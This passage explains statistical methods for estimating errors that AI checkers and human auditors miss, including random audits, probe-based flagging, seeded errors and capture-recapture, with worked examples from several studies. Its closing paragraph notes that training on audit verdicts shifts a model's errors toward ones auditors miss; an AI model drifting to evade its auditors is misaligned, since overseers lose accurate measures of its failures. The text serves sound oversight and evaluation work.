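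The most direct method is a random audit. Auditors draw a random sample of the outputs that a checker accepted and judge them by a stricter standard, such as an expert's opinion with no time limit. If they find m wrong outputs in a sample of n, and the checker accepted N outputs in all, the estimated number of undetected errors is

N × m / n

*TENSORBOUND* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) used this method to check the work of language models. The models searched 7,509 public bug reports and security records for bugs in how AI software tracks where data is stored or what may use it, and excluded 6,729 of these entries. Two people separately reviewed a random 600 of the excluded entries, without seeing the models' reasons, and found four that described such bugs. The estimate is therefore 6,729 × 4 / 600, or about 45 missed entries, with a 95 percent interval from 14 to 111.

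When errors are rare, comparing the misses with the errors caught is more informative than comparing them with all the correct decisions. About 99.3 percent of the sampled exclusions were correct, but the records that the models kept contained only 264 confirmed examples, so 45 misses overall would mean that the models overlooked about one example in seven. Li and colleagues had decided in advance to accept up to 21 misses in the sample. Twenty-one misses would have implied about 235 missed examples overall, almost as many as the study found.

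The interval accounts only for sampling error. The two reviewers initially disagreed about eight of the 600 records and finally agreed on four misses, so slightly different judgements could have changed the estimate a lot. They also counted a record as an example only if the public evidence supported it. If auditors overlook some errors, the estimate is too low by the same proportion. For example, if they caught 80 percent of the misses, a true total of 56 would produce an estimate of about 45.

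### When an audit finds nothing

Li and colleagues drew their sample in three batches of 200, and the first batch contained no misses. If they had stopped there, the formula would have given an estimate of zero. An upper limit is more useful in such cases. Statisticians calculate it with the *rule of three*: if a random sample of n outputs contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/n.

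The rule comes from the chance that n random outputs are all right, which is about (1 − p)ⁿ if a share p of all outputs are wrong. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 200 outputs, the limit is 1.5 percent, or about 100 misses among 6,729 exclusions. The later estimate of 45 misses is therefore consistent with finding none in the first batch.

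Small samples are especially unreliable when errors are very rare. In *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2017) looked for duplicate entries in a list of 858 restaurants. Only 106 of the 367,653 possible pairs were duplicates. A random 2 percent of the pairs contains about two duplicates on average, and each one adds 50 to the estimated total. About one sample in eight would contain none. Chung and colleagues also describe a chicken-and-egg problem, because an analyst can trust the estimate only if they know that the auditors found every error in the sample.

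### What happens to the flagged answers

Developers often can't afford to have people review every answer. They can use a score to flag the most doubtful ones for review and release the rest. The earlier formula from Gulati and Wunder then gives the share of unreviewed answers that are wrong, which they call the residual risk:

residual risk = e × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here e is the model's true error rate, R is the share of its errors that the score flags, and b is the share of all answers that the score flags.

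In one test, Google's Gemma 3 12B got 6.1 percent of school mathematics problems wrong. A probe of the model's internal activity flagged 5 percent of the answers, which included 48.7 percent of the errors. The residual risk was therefore 0.061 × 0.513 / 0.95, or 3.3 percent. Flagging answers by the model's own judgement caught only 26.3 percent of the errors and left a residual risk of 4.7 percent.

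The identity leaves out the flagged answers, so the error rate among all released answers also depends on what happens to the flagged ones. By the probe's figures, 610 of 10,000 answers are wrong. The 500 flagged answers include 297 of these errors, and the other 313 are released without review.

| What happens to the 500 flagged answers | Wrong answers released | Share of released answers |
|---|---|---|
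| Reviewers correct every error | 313 of 10,000 | 3.1% |
| The developer withholds all 500 | 313 of 9,500 | 3.3% |
| Reviewers miss a quarter of the errors | 387 of 10,000 | 3.9% |
| Reviewers miss every error | 610 of 10,000 | 6.1% |

R also depends on how many answers reviewers can handle. Llama 3.1 8B got 49.4 percent of a set of competition problems wrong. The probe flagged one answer in 20 for review, and nearly all of those answers were wrong, but they included only 10.1 percent of the model's errors. That is about the highest share possible when reviewers see so few answers from a model that is wrong half the time.

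Gulati and Wunder had answer keys, so they knew e and R. A developer without a key can estimate them by auditing a random sample of the unflagged answers, scaling up the number of errors found, and adding the errors that reviewers found among the flagged answers. Li and colleagues did this kind of calculation, adding the 264 confirmed examples to an estimated 45 misses, and concluded that the models had caught about 85 percent of the total, with an interval from 70 to 95 percent.

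A developer shouldn't assume that R stays the same when the model or the task changes. A probe trained on the competition problems ranked a correct Llama answer to those problems above a wrong one 86.5 percent of the time. A probe trained on the school problems did so only 59.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The two settings also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the change of problems may not explain the whole drop.

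### Planting known errors

Seeded errors offer a way to measure what reviewers miss without an answer key for the real errors. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the seeds, and real errors are equally hard to find, the real errors they caught are about 60 percent of the total:

real errors ≈ real errors found / share of seeds caught

The results in *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate the calculation. The researchers built an error checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers, where it reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. People examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 percent, so about 3.9 of the 4.66 were probably real. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had co-written, and the checker caught 60 percent of them. Dividing 3.9 by 0.6 gives about 6.5 mistakes per paper, of which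 the checker would have missed about 2.6.

Bianchi and colleagues don't make this estimate, but they describe the checker's count as conservative. With only 90 seeds, the true detection rate for such mistakes could plausibly be from 50 to 70 percent, which would mean 5.6 to 7.8 mistakes per paper. The 316 reports also came only from papers in which the checker had found a potentially serious mistake, so its reports on other papers might be correct less often.

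A bigger uncertainty is whether the planted mistakes were as hard to find as the real ones. Planted mistakes can easily be too obvious, because someone has to think of each one and usually confirms that a reviewer could detect it. If the checker caught only 30 percent of real mistakes, the average paper would contain about 13, twice the estimate.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, found that detection depends strongly on the size of the planted error. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy. They then saw an AI judge's scores and recorded how far they agreed with each. The researchers had secretly changed 34 of those scores, but excluded eight changes from the analysis as invalid tests. Among the other 26, experts caught 29 percent when the score was off by two points, 41 percent when off by three and 55 percent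 when off by four. If reviewers found 20 real errors as subtle as the two-point changes, dividing by the 29 percent catch rate would give an estimated total of 69. Using the 55 percent rate for four-point changes would underestimate the total at 36.

Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that an expert could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video, so the remaining ones can't be used to estimate how often experts miss such mistakes. One video contained a real error of roughly this kind. It placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, although cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they rated the video on their own, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it.

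Reviewers also have to check the planted errors and the real work under the same instructions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and verified that each was detectable. Two older open-weight models caught 12.1 percent when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check numbers, figures and tables. A developer who used the higher rate to correct the results of ordinary reviews would estimate little more than half the true number of errors.

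In the ordinary reviews, neither model caught any error that reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with a model's depth when it rises. If reviewers catch no seeds and no real errors of a certain type, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate for that type.

Faulty seeds can make the estimate too high, because reviewers have no reason to report a seed that isn't wrong, and this lowers the apparent detection rate. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of the mistakes that a language model had written for their benchmark and judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors and five ambiguous. They also warn that a language model may write mistakes that other models can easily detect, which would make the estimate too low.

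Training can make a good set of seeds misleading. In the earlier four-case example, seeds with the untrained model's mix of conspicuous and subtle errors would give the correct total of 300 before training. After training, the same seeds would give 57 under residue, where the true total is 120, and 111 under full migration, where it is still 300. Planting and counting each type separately corrects the estimate. Under residue, the rater finds 18 conspicuous errors and 20 subtle ones, and dividing each count by the rater's detection rate for that type gives 18/0.9 + 20/0.2 = 120. But dividing by 0.2 also makes chance variation in the number of subtle errors found five times larger.

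### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have applied the same idea, called capture-recapture, to inspections in which several people separately look for faults in the same code. If one reviewer finds n₁ errors, another finds n₂, and m errors appear on both lists, then

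total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose Ana finds 30 errors and Ben finds 24, with 18 in common. Ben found 18 of Ana's 30 errors, or 60 percent. If he also found 60 percent of all the errors, his 24 imply a total of 40. Their lists contain 36 different errors, so they both missed about four.

The errors Ana finds act as seeds for Ben, so nobody has to plant any. But they are often the easier ones to find, and they are probably easier for Ben too. Suppose the code also contains 40 subtle errors, and Ana and Ben each have only a 5 percent chance of catching any one of them. On average, each list grows by two errors, but the overlap grows by only 0.1. The estimate becomes 32 × 26 / 18.1, or about 46, although the code contains 80 errors.

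The next table shows the result if training then removes three quarters of the original 40 conspicuous errors. Ana still catches 75 percent of the remaining conspicuous errors and Ben 60 percent, and each still catches 5 percent of the subtle errors. The figures are averages.

| | Conspicuous errors | Subtle errors | Estimated total | True total | Estimated undiscovered | Truly undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
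| Before training | 40 | 40 | 46 | 80 | 6 | 40 |
| Residue | 10 | 40 | 17 | 50 | 4 | 37 |
| Full migration | 10 | 70 | 22 | 80 | 7 | 64 |

Under full migration, the estimated total falls by half while the true total stays at 80. The number of undiscovered errors rises from 40 to 64, but the estimate of that number barely changes.

To see where the bias comes from, let d₁ and d₂ be the two reviewers' chances of catching a given error. With N errors in all, the formula gives on average about

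N × (average of d₁) × (average of d₂) / (average of d₁ × d₂)

If the two reviewers find the same errors hard, the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages, so the estimate is too low. The same correlation between checkers' misses made two AI judges less useful than their separate error rates suggested. The bias would shrink again if almost all the errors were subtle, but then the two lists would rarely overlap, and the formula needs some overlap.

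The estimate is too high when reviewers tend to catch different kinds of errors. Suppose a report contains 20 arithmetic errors and 20 citation errors. Ana catches 80 percent of the arithmetic errors and 20 percent of the citation errors, and Ben does the reverse. They find 20 errors each, but only 6.4 on average appear on both lists, so the estimate is about 62 instead of 40.

This problem would affect an estimate based on Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of human and AI reviews of research papers. On average, people and AI systems commented on the same 7.2 paragraphs per paper, people alone on another 9.0, and AI systems alone on another 14.7. From these figures, the formula would estimate that about 49 paragraphs deserve comment, compared with the 31 that received any. But people wrote 80 percent of the comments on broad matters such as novelty, while AI systems wrote most of those on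 claims, experiments and formulas. Much of the gap may therefore exist because people and AI systems looked for different things, not because both missed problems.

Two reviewers can have both shared blind spots and different specialities, and the effects of these on the estimate can partly cancel. A plausible estimate therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers worked independently.

### Errors that only one person reports

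When many people check the same material, the number of errors that only one of them reports gives a clue to how many nobody reports. Chung and colleagues apply this idea to data cleaning with an estimator that Chao and Lee published in 1992, which researchers also use to estimate the number of species in an area. Its simplest form is

total ≈ c / (1 − f₁/n)

where c is the number of different errors that people reported, f₁ is the number reported only once, and n is the number of reports, counting repeats.

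Chung and colleagues simulated workers looking for 100 duplicates among 1,000 pairs of records. Each task contained 20 random pairs, and workers recognised 90 percent of the duplicates they saw. After 100 tasks, they had made 180 reports covering 83 duplicates, 30 of which were reported only once. The estimated total is 83 / (1 − 30/180), or 99.6, almost exactly the true 100.

The workers in this simulation never raised a false alarm. With workers who also reported 1 percent of the non-duplicates as duplicates, the estimate rose to 131. Workers rarely repeat each other's false alarms, so the formula counts each one as a real error that is hard to spot and gives a higher estimate of how many errors were missed.

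Chung and colleagues therefore developed SWITCH, a method that tracks the majority verdict on each record. It estimates how many verdicts will change as more people vote and corrects the error count accordingly. In tests on lists of restaurants, products and addresses, SWITCH was generally closer to the true error count than the older estimators. It initially overestimated the errors in the address list because many early reports were false alarms, but it approached the right number as more votes came in.

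SWITCH relies on the majority eventually being right. If most raters accept a wrong date because it sounds confident, more votes will confirm the mistake, and SWITCH will predict few further changes. Chao and Lee's method can't count errors that nobody recognises either. If the simulation had included 50 more duplicates that no worker could identify, the reports would have been the same and the estimate would have stayed near 100. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that SWITCH can't estimate the number of errors that are very hard to detect, and set out to count only those that enough workers would eventually find.

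### A practical audit plan

A random audit of accepted outputs is the best starting point, because it doesn't depend on how easily the original checker could find the errors. The auditors may also miss errors, so the developer can test how well they find them by planting known errors and by comparing the lists of errors each auditor found.

To estimate an error rate of around 5 percent to within 2 percentage points, auditors need to check about 460 outputs. If they find no errors in 300 outputs, the rate is probably below 1 percent, but they would need 3,000 error-free outputs to conclude that it is probably below 0.1 percent.

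Auditors can sample risky outputs more heavily if they correct for it afterwards. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 accepted answers are about medicine. The auditors check 300 medical answers and find 30 wrong, then check 300 of the other 8,000 and find three wrong. The estimate is 2,000 × 30/300 + 8,000 × 3/300, or 280 wrong answers. Treating all 600 as one random sample would give 550. A smaller sample of rejected outputs is also worth checking, because it lets the developer estimate how often the checker rejects correct work and what the true error rate is.

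Two auditors should judge each output without seeing the original verdict or each other's notes, and record their conclusions before discussing them. They should have better tools than the original raters, such as a search engine for factual claims or a full set of tests for code. Auditors with different specialities may find more errors between them, but the developer shouldn't then use capture-recapture on their combined lists. It's safer to apply it to each type of error separately and treat the result as a rough check.

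The developer should also plant errors of each important type, including subtle ones, without telling the auditors which outputs contain them. Suppose auditors check a random 600 of 10,000 accepted answers and find 24 real errors. The estimate for all 10,000 is 400 errors, with a 95 percent interval from about 260 to 590. If the auditors also catch 40 of 50 planted errors, dividing by this detection rate of 0.8 raises the estimate to 500, which would still be too low if the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones.

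Dangerous errors should be counted separately. If two of those 24 errors are dangerous, the estimate for the whole set is 33 dangerous answers, but the interval runs from about 4 to 120. A developer who mainly cares about dangerous errors therefore needs a larger sample, or one concentrated where such errors are likely. The auditors also need a definition of each severity level before they see the sample. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, 100 of the confirmed mistakes were called potentially substantive by the AI checker, the human reviewer or both, but only 62 were called that by both.

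A published audit should include the sampled outputs and each reviewer's verdicts where privacy allows. Li and colleagues released their totals but neither of these, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the reviewers' judgements.

The audit results also have to stay out of training. If a developer adds the auditors' verdicts to the reward, or repeatedly picks the model version that does best on the same audit, the model's errors will shift towards ones the auditors miss. The developer can still fix the errors the auditors find, but should then retire those outputs and seeds and use new ones for the next audit. Fresh outputs won't help much if the model has already trained on the same auditors' judgements, so at least some of the auditors, and some of their methods, should play no part in training.
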